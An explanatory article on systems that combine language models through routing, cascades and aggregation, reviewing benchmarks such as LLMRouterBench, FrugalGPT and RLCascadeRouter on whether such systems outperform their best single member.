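# When systems of different language models outperform their best member

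## Systems that combine models, and what beating the best member means

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People use these models to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. The models differ in price, speed and which questions they get right. A system that combines models calls two or more of them during one job. Its builders may want to save money by using the expensive model only for questions that need it, or to get more right answers than any one model gives.

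Researchers disagree about whether those extra right answers appear in practice. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of systems that choose between models, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) conclude that a well-designed system can outperform even the most powerful individual models. Chen (2026) measured 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that, on tasks with checkable answers, a combination rarely beats the single best model unless something in the question indicates which model to use. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as beating a model, so the terms need defining first.

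A system's pool is the set of models it can call, and each model in the pool is a member. The best member is the one that scores highest on the task set when working alone.

### Ways of combining models

A router sends each question to one member before any member has answered it. Only that member runs, which keeps the cost low. Moslem and Kelleher list the information a router can use: the wording of the question, facts about the members such as price or specialism, and in some systems feedback from earlier use. The router may choose with a simple threshold or a classifier trained on each model's past performance.

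In a cascade, a cheap member answers first, a check estimates how reliable that answer is, and the system calls a stronger member if the estimate is low. The check can use information from the answer itself that a router doesn't have, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words or a separate verifier's assessment. But each question that the cheap member appears to fail adds the cost of a second call.

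In aggregation, several members answer the same question, and a language model called the aggregator reads their answers and writes a new one. The aggregator is also called a synthesiser, judge or fuser. Some papers count voting as aggregation too, but voting only tallies the answers and returns the most common one.

An orchestrator is a model that decides which other models to call, in what order and with what instructions. Unlike a router, which chooses once, it can choose again after every reply. For example, it might split a programming task into parts, give the parts to different members, have another member test the result, and then change the plan.

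A strong-weak pairing is a pool of two models, one clearly more capable and more expensive than the other. RouteLLM, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher describe, estimates how likely the strong model is to give the better answer to each question and uses that estimate to choose which model answers. In other pairings, the weak model does most of a long task and consults the strong one at hard points, or the strong model plans the task and the weak one carries it out.

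Surveys often sort these methods by timing. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) separates methods that act before the models write, while they write, and after they have finished. The difference between selection and synthesis matters more for whether a system can outperform its members. Selection returns one member's answer unchanged, while synthesis writes an answer that may match none of theirs. Routers, votes and ordinary cascades select, aggregators synthesise, and orchestrators can do either. The distinction is not always clear. *RouterEval* (2025) describes a cascade that can synthesise, because the stronger model may correct the weaker one's answer instead of starting over. LLM-Blender, as *SWRouter* (2026) describes it, uses one component to rank the candidate answers and another to write a final answer.

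### Ten questions and three models

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Three models, A, B and C, each answer ten questions once.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 70% |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | 60% |
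| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| Oracle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 90% |

The majority vote scores ten points less than A, the best member. The vote is right on questions 1 to 6, where at least two members are right. On question 7 only A is right, and B and C outvote it. The vote could make up that loss only on a question where A is wrong and B and C are both right, and none of the ten questions is like that. This assumes that B and C give the same wrong answer to question 7. If all three answers differ and the system breaks ties in A's favour, the vote scores 70%, which is no better than using A alone.

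Language models often agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this confabulation consensus and attributes it to shared training data, prompts that push every model the same way, and the models' influence on each other when they interact. The vote's loss in the invented numbers also occurs with real models. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 current models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix.

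This seems to conflict with an old idea in machine learning. A classical ensemble is a set of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) whose decisions are combined by a rule, usually voting. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) proposed combining similar neural networks to reduce the errors on new data that remained after optimising a network's parameters and architecture. Members with different errors can correct each other, because when one is wrong the others outvote it. Three classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority vote that is right 78% of the time. A later paper, *Ensemble methods in machine learning*, credits Hansen and Salamon with showing that an ensemble is more accurate than any of its members exactly when the members are accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that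 they make different errors. A, B and C meet this condition as worded, but their vote is still less accurate than A alone. One reason is that their accuracies are unequal. Even with fully independent errors, members at 70%, 60% and 60% would produce a vote at 69.6%, just below A. The other reason is that their errors overlap, which lowers the vote's accuracy to 60%.

The last row of the table shows the oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever any member gave one. Chen traces the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva's work on combining classifiers. The oracle gain is the oracle's accuracy minus the best member's, which is 20 points here. The co-failure rate, written β, is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, here 10%. Chen proves that no system that only selects among its members' answers can have an accuracy above 1 − β. Researchers more often report the error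 correlation, written ρ, which measures how strongly two models tend to fail on the same questions. In the example, ρ is about 0.36 for A and B, 0.36 for A and C, and 0.17 for B and C.

To gain any of those 20 points, a router must send question 8 to B or question 9 to C before seeing any answers. Knowing that B scores 60% overall does not help, because A scores higher and would therefore get every question. The router needs a feature of question 8 that predicts B will succeed and A will fail, and the feature must be narrow enough to exclude questions that A gets right and B gets wrong. Suppose the router can't distinguish questions 6, 7 and 8 and sends all three to B. It gains question 8 but loses questions 6 and 7, and ends at 60%. Chen tried four routers on the pool of 15 models. The most successful recovered 9% of the oracle gain, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Another,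 a language model that read each question along with a short description of every member's strengths, sent every question to the best member and so gained nothing. Chen's explanation is that the text of a question holds little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree.

A cascade has a better chance in this example. B answers first, and A takes over whenever B's answer fails a check. With a perfect check, the system keeps B's right answers to questions 1 to 5 and 8 and sends the other four questions to A, which gets 6 and 7 right, for a total of 80%. That beats A by ten percentage points, but the gain depends entirely on the check. If the check wrongly rejects B's answer to question 8, the score is 70%. If it also accepts B's wrong answers to questions 6 and 7, the score is 50%, below either model alone.

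None of these methods can answer question 10 correctly, because they choose among the models' answers and no model gave the right one. An aggregator might still produce it, for instance by combining a correct first step from A with a correct second step from B. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses per question from each of three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions. When a model's majority vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among its 16 responses in only 43% of cases.

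A correct answer to question 10, however, would not prove that the aggregator had combined anything, because the aggregator is a language model and may have solved the problem itself. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving a small model either four candidate solutions or the bare problem. When all four candidates were wrong, voting scored zero because it can only pick one of the candidates. The aggregating model scored 15.5%, and the same model scored 27.7% from the bare problem, so reading wrong answers made it worse. With exactly one correct candidate, as in questions 7 to 9, aggregation scored 67.2%, compared with 15.6% for voting and 43.0% for a fresh attempt, although its advantage over the fresh attempt did not pass the study's statistical test. When at least two candidates were correct, voting scored 96.0% and aggregation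 88.7%, but the difference was too uncertain to show which method was better.

The test used one four-billion-parameter model, with its own earlier solutions to 60 mathematics problems as the candidates, so the result may not carry over to strong aggregators that read solutions from different models. Recombination is possible in principle. In a constructed task where two wrong candidates each contained half of the answer, the same model scored 76.7% with the candidates and zero without them.

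### Three comparisons for a claimed gain

Suppose a developer reports a score of 80% for a system built from models A, B and C. The mixture deserves credit only if the system scores higher than the best member in the same harness, repeated answers from one model at equal cost, and the best model outside the pool.

A harness is everything around a model during a test or in use: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code. If the system can search the web and A's published 70% comes from a test without search, the ten-point difference reflects the search tool as well as the mixture. The code that extracts answers can also affect scores. Chen found that an early version of the grading program, which looked for the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, had misjudged one verbose model's accuracy by 26 points. The system must also be compared with A, not with B or the pool's average, as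 Ma and Zhang's results show. They took one model's majority vote and let a second model, the helper, overrule it when enough of the helper's eight responses agreed on a different answer. With a more accurate helper, the procedure corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement they tried, and at the loosest level it corrected 9 wrong answers per 100 cases. This improved on the first model, but when the weakest of the three models received help from either of the others, the pair scored below the helper working alone. The two stronger models together showed no established gain over the better of them.

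The resampling control accounts for the extra computation a system uses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A system that asks A, B and C once each makes three attempts, and some of its gain may come from the number of attempts. The control therefore runs the same procedure with three answers from A. In the table, A fails question 8, but the table shows only a single run. If A would get question 8 right in six runs out of ten, a vote over many runs of A would almost always solve it without B. Ma and Zhang's results include a severe version of this test, in which a vote over the helper's eight responses alone scored higher than a vote over the same eight combined with sixteen from the weakest model, at every level of agreement. Researchers still dispute how often a mixture beats the control. Chen reports a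 small advantage for mixing members of similar accuracy, 2.7 points on average.

A claim that two methods use equal resources should name the unit, such as tokens, money or waiting time. Developers pay for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and written tokens usually cost more than read ones. In Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong cases, the aggregating call read 18,722 tokens on average and wrote 1,737, while the fresh attempt read 218 and wrote 8,310. The aggregating call took a median of 14 seconds, not counting the time spent producing the candidates, and the fresh attempt took 56. Which is cheaper depends on token prices and on whether the candidates already exist, and some buyers may care more about waiting time than money.

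Comparing the system with the best model outside the pool shows whether anyone needs it. If a fourth model, D, scores 90% alone, the 80% from combining A, B and C is still a gain over A. But a buyer with access to D can get a better score from a simpler setup, and has little reason to use the combination unless D is slower or more expensive. The choice of pool can make a system look impressive, because beating the best of three second-rank models is easier than beating the best model on the market. A system that led in spring may also trail a newly released model by summer.

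### Inability arguments

Whether a system can outperform its members also bears on how developers justify releasing a model. An inability argument is a case that a model is safe to release because tests show that it cannot do a given dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" and notes that developers at the time relied largely on such arguments, explicitly or not. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could use the model to cause harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out the harmful plan could also do, and checks that the model fails them even after extra training on those tasks. The conclusion is meant to hold in any realistic setting, but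 the tests cover the model only in the harness that the testers chose. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding, meaning the software that users build around a model, so they ask developers to show a margin of safety. Such software can include other models. If some harmful task required 80% on the ten questions above, testers who examined A, B and C separately would clear all three, but a cascade from B to A with a perfect check could do the task.

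## Routing: sending each question to one of thirty-three models

To build a router, developers put thousands of questions to every member and grade the answers. The grades form a grid like the ten-question table, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A small language model then turns the text of each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions on similar subjects. Developers use the grid and the embeddings to derive a rule that estimates each member's chance of answering a new question correctly. The router calls the member with the highest estimate.

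If the operator also cares about cost, the rule subtracts a penalty for it. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common formula that scores each member as (1 − λ) × estimated accuracy − λ × cost. The operator sets λ anywhere from 0 (only accuracy counts) to 1 (only cost counts).

### Similar questions or a trained predictor

Routers differ mainly in how they estimate each model's chance of answering correctly. The simplest method, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new one's and picks the model that did best on them. Avengers, a clustering router from 2025, sorts the past questions into groups in advance (64 in the tests below) and measures each model's accuracy within each group. It then sends a new question to the model with the best record in the group that the question most resembles. For example, Qwen3-8B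 is the best all-round model in one pool of small models, but it solved only 55% of the short programming problems in the MBPP dataset, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 76%. If a group consists mostly of such problems, Avengers sends its questions to the coding model. Avengers-Pro adds a setting that trades accuracy against cost. Neither version trains a neural network.

Other routers train a predictor. EmbedLLM fits a short list of numbers for each model and each question, and predicts success from the two together. MODEL-SAT trains a small language model to choose which model answers. RouteLLM (2024), an early example, chooses between only two models. A trained predictor could in principle pick up distinctions that similarity misses, such as a detail in the wording that makes a question hard for one model but not another.

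### Twenty small models and thirteen large ones

Developers of routers usually choose their own models and questions for testing, so the published gains are hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods under the same conditions. Most of the team worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Several had also developed Avengers and Avengers-Pro, so they were comparing their own methods with competitors'.

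The thirty-three models form two pools. The first has 20 open models of seven to nine billion parameters, which answered 11,480 questions from 15 datasets. The second has 13 flagship models from eight providers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which answered 12,446 questions from 10 datasets. Some datasets were used for both pools, so there are 21 in total, covering mathematics, code, logic, factual knowledge, recognising emotions, following instructions and using tools. Each model answered each question in its pool once. The routers were fitted on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%, and the scores below are averages over five random splits.

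For the small pool, the measure of a router's gain over the best single model is

Gain = (1/|D|) × Σ [Acc(a, d) / Acc(B, d) − 1],

where the sum runs over the datasets d in the set D, Acc is accuracy, a is the router, and B is the member with the highest average accuracy across all datasets. The gap to the oracle O has a similar form:

Gap = (1/|D|) × Σ [1 − Acc(a, d) / Acc(O, d)].

For the flagship pool, Li and colleagues average each system's accuracy over the datasets, then divide the router's average by the best member's. The table gives these averages, and the last column gives each average minus the best member's.

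| System | Average accuracy | Difference from best member, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | |
| Random choice | 48.8% | −19.2 |
| RouterDC | 61.3% | −6.7 |
| Best member (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0% | 0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% | +2.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% | +3.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% | +3.9 |
| Avengers | 71.9% | +3.9 |
| Best member for each dataset | 73.1% | +5.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6% | +23.6 |
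| **Flagship models** | | |
| OpenRouter (nine datasets) | 49.7% | −15.9 |
| Random choice | 53.5% | −12.5 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | −8.4 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | −6.3 |
| Best member (GPT-5) | 66.0% | 0 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | +1.7 |
| GraphRouter, accuracy setting | 67.8% | +1.8 |
| Avengers-Pro, accuracy setting | 68.6% | +2.6 |
| Best member for each dataset | 69.2% | +3.2 |
| Oracle | 85.7% | +19.7 |

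The best routers beat the best member in both pools. Avengers recovered about 17% of the oracle gain among the small models, and Avengers-Pro recovered about 13% among the flagships. Each calls one model per question, so extra attempts cannot explain the improvement.

The four leading methods in the small pool finished within 1.7 points of each other, despite large differences in complexity. MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion trainable parameters and scored 71.88%, while Avengers has none and scored 71.94%. None of the four did as well as simply sending each dataset to the model that performs best on it. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code. Better embeddings would probably not help much. When Li and colleagues replaced the embedding model with one of only 22.7 million parameters, GraphRouter's score fell by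 2.2 points, Avengers' by 0.9 and EmbedLLM's by 0.3.

In the flagship pool, the gain came from three datasets, and Avengers-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5 on the other seven. On SWE-Bench, where models repair faults in real software projects, GPT-5 solved 16.7% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3% and Avengers-Pro solved 35.2%. This dataset accounts for about 70% of the total improvement, and the average gain on the other nine is 0.9 points. Most of the advantage would disappear with a harness that suited GPT-5 better on these repairs. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gives better evidence that routing can do more than recognise the dataset, because Avengers-Pro scored 57.6% and the strongest member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.5%.

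The size of the gain also depends heavily on the formula. Li and colleagues compare overall averages and report a gain of 4.0% for Avengers-Pro. The formula for the small pool would give about 13% on the same scores, because it averages the relative gains on each benchmark and the router more than doubled GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench.

At its most accurate setting, Avengers-Pro cost about 6% more than using GPT-5 for everything. At a cheaper setting, it matched GPT-5's average accuracy and cost 31.7% less. HybridLLM and FrugalGPT never reached GPT-5's accuracy, but they had a harder task. Like RouteLLM, they could choose only between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B in this test. FrugalGPT is also strictly a cascade rather than a router.

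The only commercial system in the test was the automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one interface. Li and colleagues report that it scored 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms. The router's average leaves out the tool-use dataset, but the shortfall is almost the same, 24.2%, on the nine datasets that both systems attempted. On those nine, the router also scored below a random choice among the 13 flagships, which averaged 55.0%. It chooses from OpenRouter's own list of models, which included GPT-5 at the time, so always choosing GPT-5 would have been more accurate. However, the router cost about 23% less than GPT-5, and its designers may have given price or speed more weight than this benchmark does.

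Li and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni as products that route requests in real time. The benchmark does not test GPT-5's built-in router, because the pool contains GPT-5-medium and GPT-5-Chat as separate models.

RouterArena, a public platform that Lu and others launched in 2025, compares complete routing systems on 8,400 questions. But each system uses its own pool of models, and the platform reports overall scores without showing how each model did on each question. A system can therefore rank highly because its models are strong, even if it chooses among them badly.

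### Questions that few members get right

The routers achieve less than half of the oracle gain, and they lose the most on questions that only a few models can answer. For 410 test questions (11.9% of the test set), only one to three of the 20 models in the small pool were right. Avengers chose a correct model for 24.6% of these questions and EmbedLLM for 23.2%. Random choice would succeed on 5% to 15%, so the routers do better than chance, but they still miss about three in four. These misses account for about nine of the roughly 20 percentage points by which Avengers trails the oracle on the whole test set.

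Lu and colleagues found the same weakness across five other collections of routing data. They called a question hard if at most three members, or at most 30% of a larger pool, answered it correctly. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each collection but 53% to 81% of the routers' distance from the oracle. On these questions the correct models were spread fairly evenly across the pool, yet the routers chose the model with the best overall record almost as often as they did on all questions. That choice is sensible when the router can't tell which model will succeed, but it misses the questions that only other models answer correctly.

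### How much of the oracle gain is real

The oracle's score can also overstate how much a router could gain. A model's answers vary between runs, so some of the oracle's score comes from models that happened to be right on the recorded run. Suppose each of ten models has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that picks any one of them will be right 10% of the time. If the models succeed independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the oracle scores 55 points higher than any router could. Ten runs of one of these models would also produce at least one right answer 65% of the time, even though there would be no other model to route to.

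This example comes from Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, who is not the Chen behind the study of 67 models. He separates the two parts of the oracle's advantage. For each question i, let p(i, m) be the probability that model m answers correctly. The best possible router would know all these probabilities and choose the largest, so its expected accuracy on the question is

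R(i) = max p(i, m).

If the models' runs are independent, an oracle that takes one answer from every model has an expected accuracy of

U(i) = 1 − Π [1 − p(i, m)],

where the product runs over all the models. The difference U(i) − R(i) comes from having several draws and being able to recognise a correct one. No router that calls a single model can gain it. The rest of the oracle's lead over a given router could come from choosing better.

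Teng-Ruei Chen estimated the probabilities using 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models. The part that no router can reach was 0.4 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.5 points on MATH-500 (harder mathematics), and 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The estimates depend somewhat on how a program grades the answers, and on GPQA-Diamond they ranged from 5.1 to 6.6 points.

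The percentage of the gap to the oracle that is due to luck depends on the starting point. On GSM8K the best member scored 96.3%, the best possible router would score 99.0%, and the oracle 99.4%. Luck makes up about 12% of the gap between the best member and the oracle. It would make up about 27% of the gap between a router at 98% and the oracle, because the amount of luck stays the same while the gap shrinks.

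Teng-Ruei Chen later repeated the measurement on MATH-500 in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), using three newer models and 45,000 new answers. Two of the models, Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), write out long reasoning before they answer, and each scored 96.1%. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 76.2%. Perfect choice among the three would have added an estimated 1.27 points to Nano's score. The oracle's extra draws would have added another 0.59, about a third of the total gap between Nano and the oracle. Depending on which run supplied the answers, an oracle computed from only one recorded answer per model scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, a range about as large as the estimated gain from perfect choice.

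As a resampling control, the experiment also compared three answers from Nano, the small model, with one answer from each of the three models. Both sets included a correct answer 97.99% of the time, so mixing models offered no advantage over asking Nano repeatedly on these problems. A system would reach that accuracy only if it could always pick out a correct answer when there was one. MATH-500 leaves little room for improvement above 96%, so this result is weak evidence about harder questions.

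Lu and colleagues tested the effect of luck in another way, on a pool of nine models. They took ten answers per model to each question and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of its lead over the best router. The majority rule removes the credit for rare lucky answers but introduces a different error. If several models each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the rule will usually count at least one of them as correct, so the oracle is scored as correct too. A router that picks any one of them would still fail 40% of the time.

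Neither method removes guesses that a model repeats. A model that does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick option C on nearly every run, and if C is correct, repeated sampling makes the guess look like knowledge. GPQA gives four options, and 11 of the 20 small models scored between 23% and 34% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If eleven models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 96% of such questions. The oracle for the small pool scored 97% on GPQA, while the best member scored 59%. Real models don't guess independently, and some of the 20 clearly know part of the material, but a large share of this 38-point gap may come from lucky guesses, which a router could not predict from the question.

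### Why different routers reach the same accuracy

Routers of very different designs end up with similar scores, as expected if the predictable part of the gain is small. Lu and colleagues, at Rice University and Amazon, compared 21 routing methods on their five collections, using six embedding models. The five leading methods in each collection differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and no statistical test among them found a reliable difference. Plain kNN was among the leaders in every collection. The best combinations of method and embedding model still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

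Some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of the questions, but the questions that only one router in a pair got right were split about evenly between the two, so their total scores hardly differed. Lu and colleagues also measured how often a router ranks a model that answers correctly above one that answers wrongly. Random ranking would give 50%. In the nine-model pool, kNN scored 66.5%, and eleven other routers scored between 63.7% and 66.7%.

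The routers may have had too little training. Lu and colleagues therefore increased the training questions for the nine-model pool from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger embedding model, and trained that model together with the router. All eight routers that could be trained this way improved, by 1.24 points on average, to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. kNN also reached 69.4% with the larger dataset and embedding model, but without training the embedding model.

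This makes the predictor's design and the amount of data unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for the methods they tried. Lu and colleagues think the question contains too little information, because a model's particular difficulty with a task may only become visible once the model starts working on it. They suggest giving the router part of a model's answer, or an estimate of the model's confidence after a first attempt. The system would then have to run at least part of that attempt before deciding which model should finish the job, as a cascade does.

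## Cascades: passing a question on when the first answer looks weak

A cascade's deferral rule determines whether the system keeps the cheap model's answer or calls the next model. Usually, a check scores the answer, and the system keeps it if the score reaches a threshold τ. Raising τ passes more questions on, which costs more but catches more of the cheap model's mistakes.

The signal that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence, measured from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested several such scores, including the lowest probability of any token in the answer. They need no second call, but they are only moderately reliable. The usual measure of reliability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and the confidence scores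 in Bouchard's two-model cascades reached 0.63 to 0.80.

A cascade can also use agreement between answers to decide whether to pass a question on. *Agreement-Based Cascading* (2025) sends the question to several models and passes it on if their answers disagree. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adapts the method to repeated answers from one small model. This takes several calls per question, and the cascade still accepts a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake every time.

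The system can also use a separate scoring model, which reads the question and the answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Developers have to train the scoring model on graded examples, and it may work poorly on questions unlike those examples.

### FrugalGPT

Cascades of classifiers are older than large language models. *FrugalGPT* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied the idea to twelve commercial models with very different prices. Reading the same text cost 150 times as much with GPT-4 as with the small model GPT-J. FrugalGPT uses training examples to choose three models, their order and the thresholds for accepting an answer, within a budget.

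One test asked whether a financial headline indicated that the gold price was going up, going down, staying neutral, or none of these. GPT-J answered first, and the system kept its answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise J1-Large answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 answered the rest. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could be more accurate because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of all headlines.

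Some of that gain may come from the training data. The scoring model was a small network trained on labelled headlines from the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only eight examples in its prompt. Because there are only four possible answers, a network that can tell whether "down" is right for a headline has nearly learned to do the task itself. Across three datasets, Chen and colleagues report cost savings of up to 98% while matching the best single model's accuracy, or up to 4% more accuracy than GPT-4 at the same cost.

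### When a pair beats its stronger member

Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and a strong one 80%, and on 8% of questions only the weak model is right. Then both are right on 52% of questions, only the strong model is right on 28%, and neither is right on 12%.

| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model right | 52% | 8% | 60% |
| Weak model wrong | 28% | 12% | 40% |
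| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Using the strong model for everything gives 80%. Keeping a weak answer changes the result only when exactly one of the models is right. It gains a point for each of the 8 in the top right cell and loses a point for each of the 28 in the bottom left. If the checker accepts a share *a* of the weak model's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, the cascade's accuracy in per cent is

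80 + 8a − 28b.

If the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the cascade's accuracy is 80 + 7.2 − 2.8 = 84.4%, and the strong model runs on only 42% of the questions. If it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy is 80 + 6.4 − 11.2 = 75.2%, which is worse than using the strong model alone. The cascade beats the strong model only if the share of wrong answers accepted is less than two sevenths of the share of right answers accepted. A checker that accepts 90% of the right answers must therefore accept less than about 26% of the wrong ones. Even with a perfect checker, the cascade can't exceed 88%, because both models fail on the remaining 12% of questions.

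The formula assumes that, given whether the weak model is right, the checker's verdict is independent of whether the strong model would be right. Real checkers may violate this assumption in a way that lowers the cascade's accuracy. The questions the strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average, and the weak model's answers to them may look doubtful even when they are right. Suppose the first checker still accepts 90% of all the weak model's right answers, but only half of its right answers to questions the strong model gets wrong. The cascade then scores 81.2% instead of 84.4%.

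Chen's study of 67 models built a real cascade from GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the agreement among its answers served as the confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.90. GPT-5-nano scored 74.8% and Opus 92.1%. The study compared the cascade with random mixing, which sends some questions to Opus at random and the rest to GPT-5-nano, so its accuracy lies between the two models' scores. On questions not used to choose the threshold, the cascade scored 11.4 points higher than random mixing at the same cost.

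A cascade can beat random mixing and still score below Opus alone. If random mixing scored 80% at some budget, a cascade 11.4 points better would score 91.4%, which is still lower than Opus. The advantage Chen reports over Opus is a lower cost per correct answer, for accuracy targets above 74.8% and up to 92.1%. The cascade's advantage over random mixing depends largely on the check. When Chen added noise to the confidence score until its AUROC fell to 0.51, that advantage shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2.

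### One theory for routers and cascades

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat routing and cascading as versions of one problem, which is to get the highest expected quality within a budget. Their router picks the model with the largest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost,

where λ depends on the budget. Their cascade makes the same calculation after every answer, with updated estimates. It compares stopping now with running one more model, two more, and so on to the end of the chain. The cost of a group of models is the sum of their costs, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer among them.

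An ordinary threshold ignores most of this. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that it matches their rule only under restrictive conditions. For example, the expected cost of each model and the expected quality of each model that has not yet run must be the same for every question.

They also remove the fixed order. In what they call cascade routing, the system can start with any model and then stop or call any other. In one of their examples, model 1 costs 0.5 and has an estimated quality of 0.5, model 2 costs 1 and has an estimated quality of 0.8, and λ is 0.1. Ignoring uncertainty in the estimates, model 1 alone is worth 0.45, model 2 alone 0.70, and the two together 0.65, so the system starts with model 2. If the estimated quality of model 2's answer then drops to 0.1, stopping is worth 0 and adding model 1 is worth 0.35. The system therefore calls model 1, whereas a fixed chain from weak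 to strong could not call the weaker model after the stronger one.

The theory implies that a cascade is worth its extra calls only if seeing an answer substantially improves the estimates. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this with recorded answers from eleven models, using the true scores plus random noise as quality estimates. They measured the area under the curve of quality against cost, which averages performance over budgets ranging from the cheapest model's cost to the most expensive's. With little noise, a threshold cascade scored 84.5, a router 83.3 and cascade routing 87.2. With heavy noise, the threshold cascade fell to 69.8, below the 70.5 that a simple mix of the best-value models would score, while cascade routing scored 74.4. None of these scores compares a system with its best model used on every question.

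The largest improvement came on SWE-Bench, the software repair benchmark, where cascade routing over ten models scored 54.1 and a threshold cascade scored 38.5. But the check ran the benchmark's own tests on each repair, so its result was always correct. The threshold cascade gained little from this perfect check, because a pass-or-fail score leaves it only two settings. It can accept every first answer or keep calling models until one passes, which wastes money on faults that none of them can repair. On other tasks, with realistic estimates based on token probabilities, cascade routing led the alternatives by at most about 1.2 points.

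### A cascade that outscores GPT-5

In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate quality estimates are the wrong target, because a small error can reverse a decision while a larger one leaves it unchanged. Suppose continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. Estimates of −0.10 for continuing and 0 for stopping have a smaller total squared error than estimates of 0.25 and 0.15, but only the second pair leads to the right choice, which is to continue.

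Their system therefore learns the decisions directly, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for accuracy and low cost). At each step it can stop or call a model it has not yet used, up to three calls, and it returns the last model's answer. Huang and colleagues tested it on the 13 flagship models and ten datasets that Li and colleagues had used for routers. At its most accurate setting it scored 68.81%, while GPT-5, the best member, scored 65.12% and Avengers-Pro scored 67.84%. Its model calls cost 44% more than using GPT-5 for everything.

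Four datasets account for the whole gain. The middle column below gives the highest score of any single model on each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Best model for the dataset | RLCascadeRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 16.00% | 36.00% | 36.00% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 48.00% | 54.01% | 58.40% |
| ArenaHard (following instructions) | 70.35% | 78.10% | 76.67% |
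| Tau2 (using tools) | 69.05% | 69.05% | 73.81% |
| Average of the other six | 74.63% | 75.63% | 74.42% |

SWE-Bench contributes about half of the improvement, and there the system only equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone. The system's input also includes a label for the dataset each question comes from, which a deployed system would lack. Given that label, using the best model for each dataset would average 69.1% with one call per question, although that figure depends on choosing the models with hindsight. The ten scores that Huang and colleagues print for their system also average 69.1%, not the 68.81% they report, so the row contains a small error.

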